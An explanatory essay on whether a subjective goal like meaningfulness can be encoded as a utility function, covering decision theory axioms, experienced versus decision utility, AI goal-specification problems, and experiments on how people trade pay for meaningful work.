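# Can a subjective goal such as meaningfulness be written as a utility function?

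## What it means to encode a goal, and why meaningfulness is a hard case

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers or that are better. Economists use these functions to describe choices, decision theorists use them to work out what a consistent person would choose under risk, and programmers use them to give a machine a target. Many goals are fairly easy to encode because anyone can check the result, such as a company's profit or the winner of a chess game. Other goals, such as the sense that one's life or work is meaningful, are mainly or wholly features of a person's experience. People disagree about whether a utility function can capture a goal of this kind, with answers ranging from "easily" to "not even in principle".

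Meaningfulness is the quality that makes a life or activity seem, or be, worthwhile and significant (philosophers disagree about which). People disagree about whether it can be encoded partly because they use "encode" for different tasks, so it helps to start with the simplest case, with one person and three outcomes.

### Three outcomes and their numbers

Ana, a hypothetical person, is deciding how to spend next year. She could work in a hospice, which would be hard but meaningful to her. She could also take a comfortable job that would feel meaningless to her, or a tedious one that would feel just as meaningless and lack the comfort. She ranks the hospice first, the comfortable job second and the tedious job last.

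Any three numbers in that order make a utility function for Ana, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1. Decision theorists call such numbers ordinal, because they give only a ranking. An outcome is the function's input, described in as much detail as the person cares about, so "the hospice year" can include how the year feels to Ana.

Ordinal numbers are not enough to compare options that involve chance. Suppose a coin toss will send Ana either to the hospice or to the tedious post. On the first set of numbers the gamble averages 2, the same as the comfortable year. On the second set it averages 50.5, far better than the comfortable year. Both sets fit Ana's ranking, so the ranking can't determine how the gamble compares with the comfortable year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes the same point with two prospects whose averages swap order when the outcomes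 are renumbered without changing their ranking. Comparing gambles requires cardinal numbers, which represent the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes as well as their order.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive cardinal utilities from preferences alone. The encyclopedia illustrates the method with holiday destinations, and the same steps work for Ana. She can choose the comfortable year for certain, or a lottery that gives her the hospice year with probability *p* and the tedious year otherwise. She takes the lottery if *p* is close to 1 and the comfortable year if *p* is close to 0. If she is indifferent at *p* = 0.7, and we assign 0 to the tedious year and 1 to the hospice year, then the comfortable year has the same utility as the lottery, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

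If Ana had been indifferent at *p* = 0.1, the comfortable year would have had a utility of 0.1, barely above the tedious one. That utility function would describe someone who cared a great deal about meaning and rather little about comfort. So the procedure does measure how much a person cares about meaning, at least compared with the other things on offer.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

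The procedure assumes that Ana judges a lottery by the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Why should she? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered in 1944 with a theorem that replaces this assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
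- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when the same chance of some third thing replaces part of each.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. If *u* represents Ana's preferences, so does *a·u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. For example, multiplying her utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 by 50 and adding 10 gives 10, 45 and 60, and the ratio of the two gaps is still seven to three.

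The theorem gives no absolute level of utility and no way to compare two people's utilities, which matters a good deal when the goal is a feeling. In the holiday example, two travellers can have identical utility functions even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Similarly, a colleague of Ana's could have exactly her utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 while finding all three years slightly bleak.

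Each of the four axioms can be challenged. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences pays a little for each swap around the circle and ends up where she began, but poorer. Independence is harder to defend. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a sure $2,400, which is like holding 100 tickets that each pay $2,400, to a lottery of 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But when 66 of the $2,400 tickets are made worthless in both options, the same people prefer 33 chances of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. These choices violate independence, and many people who make them do not feel irrational afterwards.

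Ana's preferences violate continuity if she puts meaning strictly above comfort, so that any chance of the hospice year, however small, beats the comfortable year for certain. Then no value of *p* leaves her indifferent. She prefers comfort when *p* is zero and the lottery when *p* is anything above zero, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent her preferences. People do talk about meaning in these terms, but it is less clear whether they live by them. In a parallel example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people deny that they would accept any chance of death in return for $10, yet the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

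Completeness is probably the most doubtful axiom here. If "preference" just means what a person picks, the axiom holds automatically, since she has to pick something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, and a person may have no such judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes several ways this can happen, with different consequences for Ana. She may not have thought hard enough about the hospice, in which case reflection will fill the gap in one definite way and a utility function can then represent her preferences. Or reflection could fill the gap in more than one way, so that several functions fit her equally well. Or comfort and meaning may not be comparable, as some people find when they ask whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. In that last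 case someone could still write a function that ranks her three years, but they would have to make up the order.

### Two things called utility

Suppose Ana's preferences pass all four tests. Her utility function then describes what she would choose, not how the years would feel. People have used the word "utility" for both, and that history explains much of the present confusion.

Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, understood utility in terms of pleasure and pain. Nineteenth-century economists did too, and some hoped to make the idea exact. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth argued that mathematics could be applied even to rough "estimates of quantity of pleasure". He also imagined an ideal instrument, the hedonimeter, that would continually record the height of a person's pleasure. Its needle would flicker with the passions, hold steady during intellectual work and sink towards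 zero for hours. His fellow economist Jevons, reviewing the book, thought it very remarkable and noted that Edgeworth proposed to treat pleasure as physicists treated electricity, as an invisible energy that could be handled mathematically.

Nobody built an instrument that could measure pleasure accurately, and Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that without one, social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to remove cardinal utility from economics altogether. Four years later, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most economists did not go that far. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later brought back cardinal utility, but they derived it from a person's preferences, whereas the older theory had used it to explain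 them.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gave the two ideas the names now in use. Decision utility is the number that an observer infers from what a person chooses or prefers. Experienced utility is the felt quality of an experience, treated as a quantity. The paper's example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. People without amnesia can also choose the option that feels worse, because they misremember or mispredict how it feels. Ana, for example, may pick the hospice because she expects to find the work meaningful, and then find that she does not.

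Kahneman and colleagues had pleasure and distress in mind, which is too narrow for meaning. A hedonimeter might well score Ana's hospice year below the comfortable one, since the work is hard and often sad, but she is after a different felt quality. Kahneman and colleagues' analysis applies only where a separate value judgement has already established that experienced utility is what counts. In *Back to Kahneman* (2024), the psychologist Daniel Read proposed two conditions for such a judgement to be sound, one of which is that the measurement should capture every relevant aspect of the experience. A pleasure meter would fail that condition in a hospice, and although a meter for felt meaning might pass, no one knows how to make one.

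### Four senses of "encode"

"Can meaningfulness be encoded?" is four questions, because encoding a goal can mean representing it by numbers, specifying the function's inputs, evaluating the function in a given case, or optimising it. Winning at chess can be encoded in all four senses. A win, a draw and a loss score 1, ½ and 0, the rules of the game define a win, anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won by looking at the final board, and a program that optimises the score wins real games.

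Meaningfulness may be easy to represent as a utility function, since the numbers exist if Ana's preferences satisfy the axioms. But those numbers are attached to three labelled years, and the theorem doesn't explain why the hospice year gets a 1. If Ana were offered a fourth option, such as a year of teaching, nobody could work out its number from the other three without asking her again. A specification would describe the features that make a year score high, in terms that whoever uses the function can apply.

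Such a description may not exist. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on machines with human-friendly goals, the physicist Tegmark (2014) imagines a program that must get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Once it has a complete scientific understanding of people, it finds no souls and has no goal left. Tegmark suggests that an instruction to maximise the meaningfulness of human life could end the same way. The analogy seems weaker for a felt sense of meaning than for meaning as some further fact about a life. People do have the feeling, whatever scientists eventually conclude about it, whereas nobody has directly experienced a soul arriving in heaven.

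A goal can also be clearly specified and still be impossible to evaluate. "The number of hours this year in which Ana feels that her work matters" is a fairly good definition, but Ana's employer cannot find the number by watching her. Tegmark describes the same problem on a far larger scale. A function that gave a "goodness" value to every possible arrangement of the particles in the universe would have to cover more than a googolplex of arrangements (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), which no computer could do. Most of those arrangements contain no people or planets at all, so human experience offers no guide to how good they are.

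Finally, a number can be accurate until somebody tries to raise it. Ana's diary entries may track her sense of meaning rather well while the diary is private, but if the hospice's funding depends on them, they may go up for other reasons.

The four senses do not follow a strict order. Ana can often tell whether a week has been meaningful without being able to define the word, so she can evaluate meaningfulness in her own case without being able to specify it. Several proposals for encoding subjective goals start from this ability.

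### What a program can compute

Specifying a goal is harder than having one, especially for a programmer, who must define every term. In *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of machines far more capable than people, Bostrom (2014) asks how someone would write a utility function that scores possible worlds by the happiness they contain. He writes, "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives." Defining happiness through other broad human concepts, such as the enjoyment of one's potential, leaves those concepts to be defined in turn. The definition has to end in operations that the machine can carry out, and ultimately in arithmetic and the contents of memory registers.

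Bostrom says that similar problems would arise for justice, freedom or ecological balance, so his argument does not depend on happiness being a feeling. But it has a well-known weakness. In a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 20*, part of an online reading group on the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compared it to 1960s arguments that a device that only shuffles registers could not produce anything as complicated as intelligence. The comparison is fair. Programmers don't define a cat in terms of registers either. The program learns to recognise cats from a large number of labelled pictures.

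Unlike a cat in a picture, a felt sense of meaning can be observed only by the person who has it. If a picture of a cat is labeled wrongly, a second person can look and correct the label. The label on Ana's year comes from Ana, and nobody else can observe what she felt to check it. This problem is separate from the lack of a definition of meaningfulness in computable terms. Learning from examples may get around the missing definition, but it does not let anyone else check the labels, because the examples are already somebody's reports.

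Kahneman and colleagues argue that the widely held view that privacy is an obstacle to measurement is incorrect. They point out that the loudness of a noise is as private as any pleasure, yet psychologists have measured it for decades. Psychologists vary the physical sound, collect reports, and find that the relation between the two takes much the same form from one person to the next, as it also does for the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. This is a good reply for pain and sweetness, but it depends on having a physical quantity to vary, such as the strength of the current or the concentration of sugar. It is hard to say what the corresponding quantity would be for meaning. Hours at a bedside would not work, since one person may find them full of meaning and another unbearable.

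So designers who want to use such a goal turn to correlates. A correlate is an observable sign that stands in for an experience, such as a survey answer, a behaviour like staying in a job, or a brain measurement. The machine's function takes the correlate as its input, so it captures the goal only as well as the correlate tracks the experience.

### Five answers

On the most permissive view, any consistent ranking of experiences has a utility function, so the question is settled once Ana can rank her three years. Others hold, with Edgeworth, that experience is itself a quantity, which people can in principle measure and add up over time. Some take a more practical position, accepting that the feeling can't be measured directly but holding that outward signs are good enough substitutes. Others would define the function by the person's own judgement, so that the target is whatever Ana would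 call meaningful and part of the machine's task is to find out what that is. Still others deny that any function could capture meaningfulness, however much anyone knew about Ana.

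## The view that any consistent ranking of experiences has a utility function

The most permissive view relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whose four axioms restrict how a person ranks lotteries but not what the prizes can be. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) defines lotteries as probability measures on "some set" of final outcomes. The set could contain sums of money, a year of feeling useful, or an afternoon of boredom. If Ana can consistently rank these outcomes and gambles over them, she has a utility function for them.

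Meaningfulness is like most other goals in this respect. Nobody can directly observe how much a traveller wants to go to Cardiff, but economists can still write a utility function for her holidays because they need only her preferences. People can have preferences about their own feelings too.

### Ana's years and how they feel

Suppose Ana, who compared three jobs in the earlier example, now compares three years by what they would be like for her: a hard but meaningful year, a comfortable year that feels meaningless, and a tedious year that feels just as meaningless. We can give the meaningful year a utility of 1 and the tedious year a utility of 0. Ana is indifferent between the comfortable year and a lottery with a 60% chance of the meaningful year and a 40% chance of the tedious one. By the same method as before, the comfortable year has a utility of 0.6.

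The comfortable job got 0.7 earlier, on a scale with the hospice job at the top, and the comfortable year gets 0.6 here. The two numbers are compatible because the hospice job might not turn out to be meaningful. Suppose Ana thinks there is a six-in-seven chance that it will, and that otherwise the year will be as bad for her as the tedious one. Then the hospice job is a lottery with an expected utility of 6/7, or about 0.86, and 0.6 is exactly 70% of 6/7.

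The numbers also apply to choices Ana hasn't been asked about. Say a school offers her a job that she thinks has a 50% chance of being meaningful, a 20% chance of being merely comfortable and a 30% chance of being tedious. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.62, so she should slightly prefer it to a certain comfortable year, which has a utility of 0.6. If the chance of meaning were 45% and the chance of tedium 35%, the expected utility would be 0.57 and she should turn the job down.

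None of this requires measuring meaning. The comfortable year's 0.6 is a decision utility, which reflects how much Ana wants that year compared with the other two. It can't be an amount of felt meaning, since she describes that year as having none. This view doesn't depend on whether the feeling itself comes in amounts.

### Goals that depend on how a result came about

People often care how something happened as well as what happened. Suppose Ana spends a year raising money for a hospice garden. The hospice could get the same garden in two ways. Her letters and collections could pay for it, or her rich uncle could supply all the money through invented donors without her ever finding out.

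If the only outcome on Ana's list is "the hospice gets a garden", her utility function has to give both versions the same number. But she can list two outcomes, "achieved by my own effort" and "secretly done for me", and give the first 1 and the second 0.4. The theorem applies to the longer list just as it did to the shorter one. There is some evidence that people do value their own effort in this way. Norton, Mochon and Ariely, in *The IKEA Effect*, had people assemble IKEA boxes, fold origami and build Lego sets, and found that people's own labour made them value the results more. (Admittedly, fondness for one's own storage box is some way from a meaningful life.)

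The longer list has two problems. First, Ana's year feels the same to her in both versions, so a function that gives them different numbers no longer takes only experiences as inputs. Anyone who thinks that meaningfulness lies wholly in experience would have to give them the same number. Second, the numbers can't come from Ana's choices. She can't choose a year in which her uncle deceives her, because she would then know about it. She can say which year she would prefer, but that answers a hypothetical question, and no later choice of hers will confirm it.

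### Redescription and its limits

Philosophers call this redescription, and they have mostly used it to defend the axioms against apparent counterexamples. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who takes the middle-sized slice of cake when offered three sizes, but the small slice when offered only the small and middle-sized ones. The guest seems to prefer the middle slice to the small one and then the reverse. However, if she follows a rule of never taking the largest slice, then taking the middle slice when a larger one is available and taking it when it is the largest are different outcomes for her, so her choices are consistent.

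If outcomes could be redescribed freely, everyone would count as consistent. Suppose Ana picks the hospice over the comfortable job, the comfortable job over the tedious one, and the tedious one over the hospice. Her choices seem to form a circle, which would expose her to a money pump. But someone could count a hospice year in which she gave up comfort as a different outcome from one in which she avoided tedium, and split the other two jobs in the same way. Her three choices would then involve six outcomes, each appearing only once, so there would be no circle. This works for any pattern of choices, so calling Ana consistent would no longer rule anything out. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how people interpret outcomes, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

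The philosopher John Broome replied that two outcomes should count as distinct if and only if the difference between them could give someone a rational reason to prefer one. This constraint allows the polite guest's distinction, since it is reasonable to care about not taking the biggest slice. It also allows the distinction in the case of Ana's garden, at least for anyone who thinks it reasonable to want one's achievements to be real. It doesn't allow circular Ana's distinction unless she can explain why having turned down comfort should make a hospice year worse.

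Broome's constraint restores the axioms' content, but I think it weakens the permissive view, which was meant to accept a person's ranking as it stood. Someone must now decide which preferences are rational before applying the theorem, and when the goal is meaning, that judgement may depend on their view of what makes a life worthwhile.

 

Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could mean two things here. If it means that a preference fits with the rest of what the person wants, the guest's politeness is enough. If it means that the preference is justified, we would have to ask whether politeness was called for, and perhaps what justifies politeness as a social institution. They also endorse the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a reason someone could have had may not be the reason she did have; the guest may have taken the small slice absent-mindedly. On the alternative drawn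 from Dreier's work, two outcomes differ only if the person actually prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the best of the available principles, although it is hard to apply when the person wouldn't recognise the theorist's distinctions. It is fairly easy to apply to Ana's garden, because someone can describe the two versions and ask her.

Their main complaint is that redescriptions tend to be sketchy, and that they fall apart when someone works out the details. They illustrate this with Allais's problem, in a version with 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of francs:

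| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky option | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe option | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky option | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But the two choices differ only on balls 12–100, and within each choice both options pay the same on those balls. According to the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom, a payment common to both options shouldn't affect the choice. Defenders of the principle reply that winning nothing on ball 11 is worse in the first choice, because it comes with regret at having passed up a guaranteed 100 million. They therefore count "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" as different outcomes.

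Baccelli and Mongin then test actual theories of regret. Regret compares what a person won with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. On ball 11 the other option pays 100 million in both choices, so the regret is the same, and someone who wants to minimise her greatest regret will play safe both times or take the risk both times. Disappointment explains Allais's choices better, because it compares the prize with the same option's average payout. The risky option averages 139 million in the first choice and 50 million in the second, so winning nothing is more disappointing in the first. A sufficiently cautious person who dislikes disappointment will choose as Allais did, but this theory violates the sure-thing principle, which the defenders set out to save.

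Other philosophers are more sympathetic to redescription. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) largely endorses it. Mongin and Baccelli acknowledge this in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020), where they criticise the approach. Wolfgang Schwarz would also keep the simple expected-utility rule and put the constraints on the utility function, though he concedes this may be inconvenient for some applications.

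The criticism seems less damaging for a goal like Ana's than for Allais's problem, because a redescription is not empty if the same distinction has to hold across many choices. Ana can say in advance that her own effort matters to her. If she would happily let a ghostwriter produce her memoirs and take the credit herself, that would count against her claim.

### Utility functions with beliefs and feelings as inputs

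Economists have also built models in which mental states enter the utility function directly. In 1989 John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games, in which a player's payoff can depend on what the players believe as well as on what they do. In one of their examples, a woman decides whether to send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him.

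Suppose her payoff is the probability he had assigned to not receiving the gift she sends. If he is 80% sure of flowers, her payoff is 0.2 for flowers and 0.8 for chocolates, so she sends chocolates. But if he anticipates this and expects chocolates, she does better with flowers. His expectations match her behaviour only if he thinks the two gifts equally likely and she chooses between them with equal probability. Her payoff depends on his beliefs, so nothing about the gifts themselves would explain this. Feeling needed may work similarly. Ana's work could be meaningful to her partly because she believes her patients are counting on her.

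In 2001, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to the feelings people have while they wait to learn an outcome. Their model assigns utility to psychological states instead of physical prizes. Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of getting the hospice job and can hear the result today or in six months, and hearing early wouldn't change anything she does. A utility function defined only over jobs gives both dates the same value. Now suppose the function is defined over how she might feel during those six months, with 1 for knowing she has the job, 0 for knowing she hasn't, and 0.7 for hopeful uncertainty. Hearing today is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.7, so she should wait. Someone who found uncertainty agonising might score it at 0.2 and ask to hear today.

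Caplin and Leahy also showed that such feelings can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. A plan that appeals to Ana because it will spare her months of worry may lose its appeal once those months are over. So adding feelings to the inputs can explain some puzzling choices, but it makes it harder to say whether the function should represent her earlier ranking or her later one.

Leigh Caldwell thinks the whole approach is mistaken. *Cognitive goods, normal goods and the market for information* (Caldwell, 2019) begins with Thomas Schelling's observation that millions of viewers grieved when the fictional dog Lassie died. Caldwell argues that such states have "no well-behaved utility function", partly because preferences about one's income relative to other people's can't satisfy all the usual conditions. He concedes in a footnote that these preferences could satisfy them if people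 simply disliked others earning more, but he finds that implausible. One of his own proposed axioms for mental states is that people have preferences between them, which is already a good part of what a utility function requires.

Caldwell's more useful point is that people cannot simply choose a mental state, since each state depends on the previous one and on what the senses take in. They have to reach it indirectly, through things they can buy or do. Evidence about how much they want meaning therefore has to come from their choices among activities, such as jobs.

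### Trading money for meaning

Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Jane McCafferty argued in *The Economics of Meaning* (2004) that economics should take meaning into account. They drew on Caplin and Leahy's paper and on earlier work about regret and identity.

 

Their suggestion fits the permissive view well. If meaning is one of the things people want, we should expect them to give up some money to get it.

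In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested this with Lego. They paid 40 male Harvard undergraduates to assemble identical 40-piece Bionicle figures, each of which took about ten minutes at first. The men earned $2.00 for the first figure, $1.89 for the second, and so on down in steps of 11 cents, until they earned 2 cents for the twentieth and any later ones. Each man's only decision was when to stop.

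For half of them, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the other half, the Sisyphus condition, the experimenter took each figure apart while the man built the next one, and handed him back the pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and earned $14.40, while the Sisyphus group built 7.2 and earned $11.52. The median man stopped when the pay reached $1.01 in the first group and $1.40 in the Sisyphus group, so it took roughly 40% more money to keep the men working when the experimenter kept undoing their work.

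The researchers had already found something similar with 104 MIT students, who searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter "s". They were paid 55 cents for the first sheet and 5 cents less for each one after that. Students completed 9.03 sheets on average when they wrote their names on the sheets and the experimenter looked each one over and filed it. They completed 6.77 when the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking, nearly as few as the 6.34 they completed when he shredded them.

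The Lego results also suggest what form the utility function would have to take. In the simplest version, the utility of each figure is the pay plus a fixed bonus for meaning, minus the effort. Faster builders, who give up less time per figure, should then build more figures in both groups. The correlation between speed and output was 0.84 in the first group but only 0.25 in the Sisyphus group. Practice makes people faster, so the researchers checked again using only the time for the first figure, and the gap remained (0.45 against −0.27). Meaning seems to have changed how the men weighed time against money, which a sum of separate terms would not capture. With 20 men in each group, this evidence is suggestive at best.

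The main result has other possible explanations, since watching someone dismantle one's work could feel insulting or like a hint to stop. The researchers recorded how long the men worked but didn't measure how meaningful they found it. Each man also saw only one condition, so the experiment shows that groups will work for less when the work seems to have a point, but it can't show that any individual has the consistent ranking the theorem requires.

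A larger study adapted the letter-search design to a real labour market. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, to mark cells in medical images. They thanked one group and told them they were helping researchers identify tumour cells. They gave a second group no explanation, and told a third that nobody would keep their work. In the first group, 80.6% of people completed at least one image, compared with 76.2% in the second and 72.3% in the third, and 45.6% completed five or more, compared with 37.1% in the second. The third group completed about as many images as the second, but less accurately.

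This study did ask people how meaningful they found the task. On a five-point scale, the tumour group averaged 4.37, the group with no explanation 3.54, and the group whose work would be discarded 3.44. The last two averages are not significantly different, even though the third group did worse work. People in that group may have found the task no less meaningful after the warning, and simply learned from it that nobody would check their work. The most discouraged people may also have left before the survey, since only those who finished answered it.

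These tasks lasted minutes, whereas Ana is choosing how to spend a year. *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 3,000 office workers at a multinational company for two years. The researchers invited a randomly chosen half to a workshop on finding their purpose in life and considering whether their job fits it. The invitation raised the yearly exit rate from 13.2% to about 16%, and fewer workers performed below the expected standard, partly because weak performers left and partly because others improved.

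Ashraf and colleagues model meaning as reducing the burden of effort by an amount that depends on the person and the job. They also use survey answers and pay records to estimate a "money-meaning frontier", the combinations of pay and meaning that leave a worker indifferent between staying and going. This is close to an indifference curve, which economists usually use to draw a utility function. It slopes downwards, so workers with less meaningful jobs need more pay to stay. But fewer than half of the workers answered the survey, and the curve describes differences between workers, so it may not match the trade-off that any one of them would make.

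The frontier was also flatter among the workers who had received the invitation, partly because people with high pay and little meaning had left. But the workshop, a day of telling stories about one's childhood, also seems to have changed what the remaining workers said they cared about. If so, a utility function fitted the week before may be out of date.

### From having a function to using one

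People may not have settled preferences. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reviewed evidence that irrelevant cues can change how much people value ordinary products and experiences, and challenged the assumption that people know their own tastes. No single utility function describes Ana's preferences if her indifference point is 60% on Monday and 40% on Thursday because someone phrased the question differently, or if she can't compare comfort with meaning at all.

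But if her preferences are stable and satisfy the axioms, the permissive view is right that she has a utility function, and that it gives meaning as much weight as she does. Her employer could have a copy of it, with 1 for a meaningful year, 0.6 for a comfortable one and 0 for a tedious one. To use it, he would still have to know which kind of year she was having, because of two years with the same hours and the same patients, one could score 1 and the other 0.

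Other people's guesses are only a partial substitute. When Ariely and colleagues paid a separate group to predict the results of the Lego experiment, most correctly guessed which condition would produce more figures, but on average they predicted only about half the actual difference. Ana can usually do better by consulting her own feelings. But with the garden, even she can't tell whether the year scored 1 or 0.4, because only her uncle knows.

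## The view that experience is a quantity that can be measured and added up

Bentham and Edgeworth's successors would start with how Ana's year feels rather than how much she wants it. They would record how good or bad each moment is for her and add up the results. The utility function then takes a person's experience over time as its input and gives the total as its output.

### From Bentham's list to the area under a curve

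Bentham proposed judging a pleasure by its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. He added its fecundity (the chance that more pleasure will follow), its purity (the chance that pain won't follow) and its extent (the number of people it affects). Most of these matter only to someone deciding what to do. Once a pleasure is over, it is certain, and anyone adding up the whole period will separately count any pleasures or pains that followed it. If we are interested in only one person, extent doesn't matter either, which leaves intensity and duration.

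Edgeworth's hedonimeter would plot the intensity of pleasure over time. The quantity of happiness between two dates would be the area between the curve and the zero line, so an hour at intensity 4 would equal two hours at intensity 2.

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues turned this picture into a theory. They begin with instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, as measured by the person's reports at the time or by physiological signs. In its simplest form, their formula for the value of an episode is

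total utility = ∫ *u*(*t*) d*t*

where *u*(*t*) is the instant utility at time *t*, and the integral sign means adding up over every moment from the start of the episode to the end. If Ana's feelings are steady within each hour, the integral is just the sum of her hourly numbers.

The formula follows from conditions on how the value of an episode depends on its moments. Three of them are enough for a slightly more general version:

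- Neutral time: adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad doesn't change the total.
- Monotonicity: making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Separability: replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

Kahneman and colleagues proved that these conditions hold if and only if we can rank episodes by the integral of *v*(*u*(*t*)). The function *v* converts ratings into amounts, never decreases as the rating rises, and is zero for a neutral moment. The ratings need only be ordinal, with a neutral point, because comparisons between long and short episodes determine *v*. For example, if one hour at +6 is exactly as good as five hours at +2, then an hour at +6 counts five times as much as an hour at +2, even though 6 is only three times 2. If the ratings are already cardinal, which is disputed,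 *v* is unnecessary and the simple formula applies.

Separability is the most demanding condition, and it is clearly false of activities. Kahneman and colleagues point out that whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They therefore apply the condition to feelings instead. If tennis has made you too tired to enjoy the walk, the walk gets a low rating, which already includes the morning's effect on the afternoon. Once each moment has been rated, their order doesn't affect the total, so two years with the same number of hours at each level have the same total even if one got steadily better and the other steadily worse.

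This deals with the effect of earlier events on later feelings but can't deal with the reverse, because nothing that happens in the afternoon can change how the morning felt.

### Why memory is a poor guide

It would be much easier to ask Ana in December how her year had been. Kahneman and colleagues distrust such answers because people in experiments remembered episodes differently from how they had reported them at the time.

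In one of these experiments, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice, using a different hand each time. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, during which the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half did the short trial first. Throughout both trials, they rated their pain from 0 to 14 on a meter. The experimenter then told them they would repeat one of the trials and let them choose which.

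The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, so its total must be higher. Yet 69% of people chose to repeat it. Of the 21 people whose pain fell noticeably in the last half-minute (from an average of 8.5 to 4.4), 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new people who didn't have to report their pain during the trials, 65% chose the long one.

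Kahneman and colleagues explain these choices by the peak–end rule. People's judgement of a past episode is close to the average of its most intense moment and its end. If the worst pain for those 21 people was about 8.5, the short trial would average 8.5 in memory and the long one about 6.5. The length of the episode has little or no separate effect, which psychologists call duration neglect. Among colonoscopy patients in Toronto, the correlation between the length of the procedure and their later rating of it was only 0.03, although some procedures took far longer than others.

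People prefer less pain. Everyone in the cold-water experiment took their hand out as soon as they could, and most knew which trial had been longer. When researchers describe a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always choose the short one. They seem to choose the long one by mistake only when they compare their memories of the two.

These were short episodes in which people had nothing to do except put up with the discomfort, so the results may not apply to a year in a hospice. In 2022, Balca Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 samples and found strong support for the peak–end rule, but the average of the whole experience predicted people's later judgements just as well. Memory may therefore be a better guide to how an episode felt on average than the cold-water experiment suggests, although an average leaves out how long the episode lasted.

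Kahneman later distinguished between the experiencing self, who lives through each moment, and the remembering self, who looks back and decides what to do next. There is a good case for siding with the experiencing self about pain, since a minute of pain hurts just as much if the person later forgets it. The case is weaker for meaning, because people often realise that something was meaningful only when they look back on it, and they aren't obviously mistaken.

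### Adding up felt purpose

Kahneman and colleagues wrote about pleasure and distress, but the same mathematics works for any feeling that varies from moment to moment. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan argues that purpose is such a feeling. In the moment, teaching a child to read can feel worthwhile and a third hour of television can feel pointless. According to Sociology Lens' *My Happiness Experiment*, his book *Happiness by Design* recommends that people look through their days for the activities that bring them the most pleasure or purpose. If Dolan is right, a hedonimeter could draw a second curve for purpose, and the meaningfulness of Ana's year could be the area under it.

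Nobody has such an instrument, but Kahneman and other colleagues introduced a rough substitute, the day reconstruction method, in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). People divide the previous day into episodes and report how long each one lasted and how they felt during it. The reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling, in which people record their feelings as they have them.

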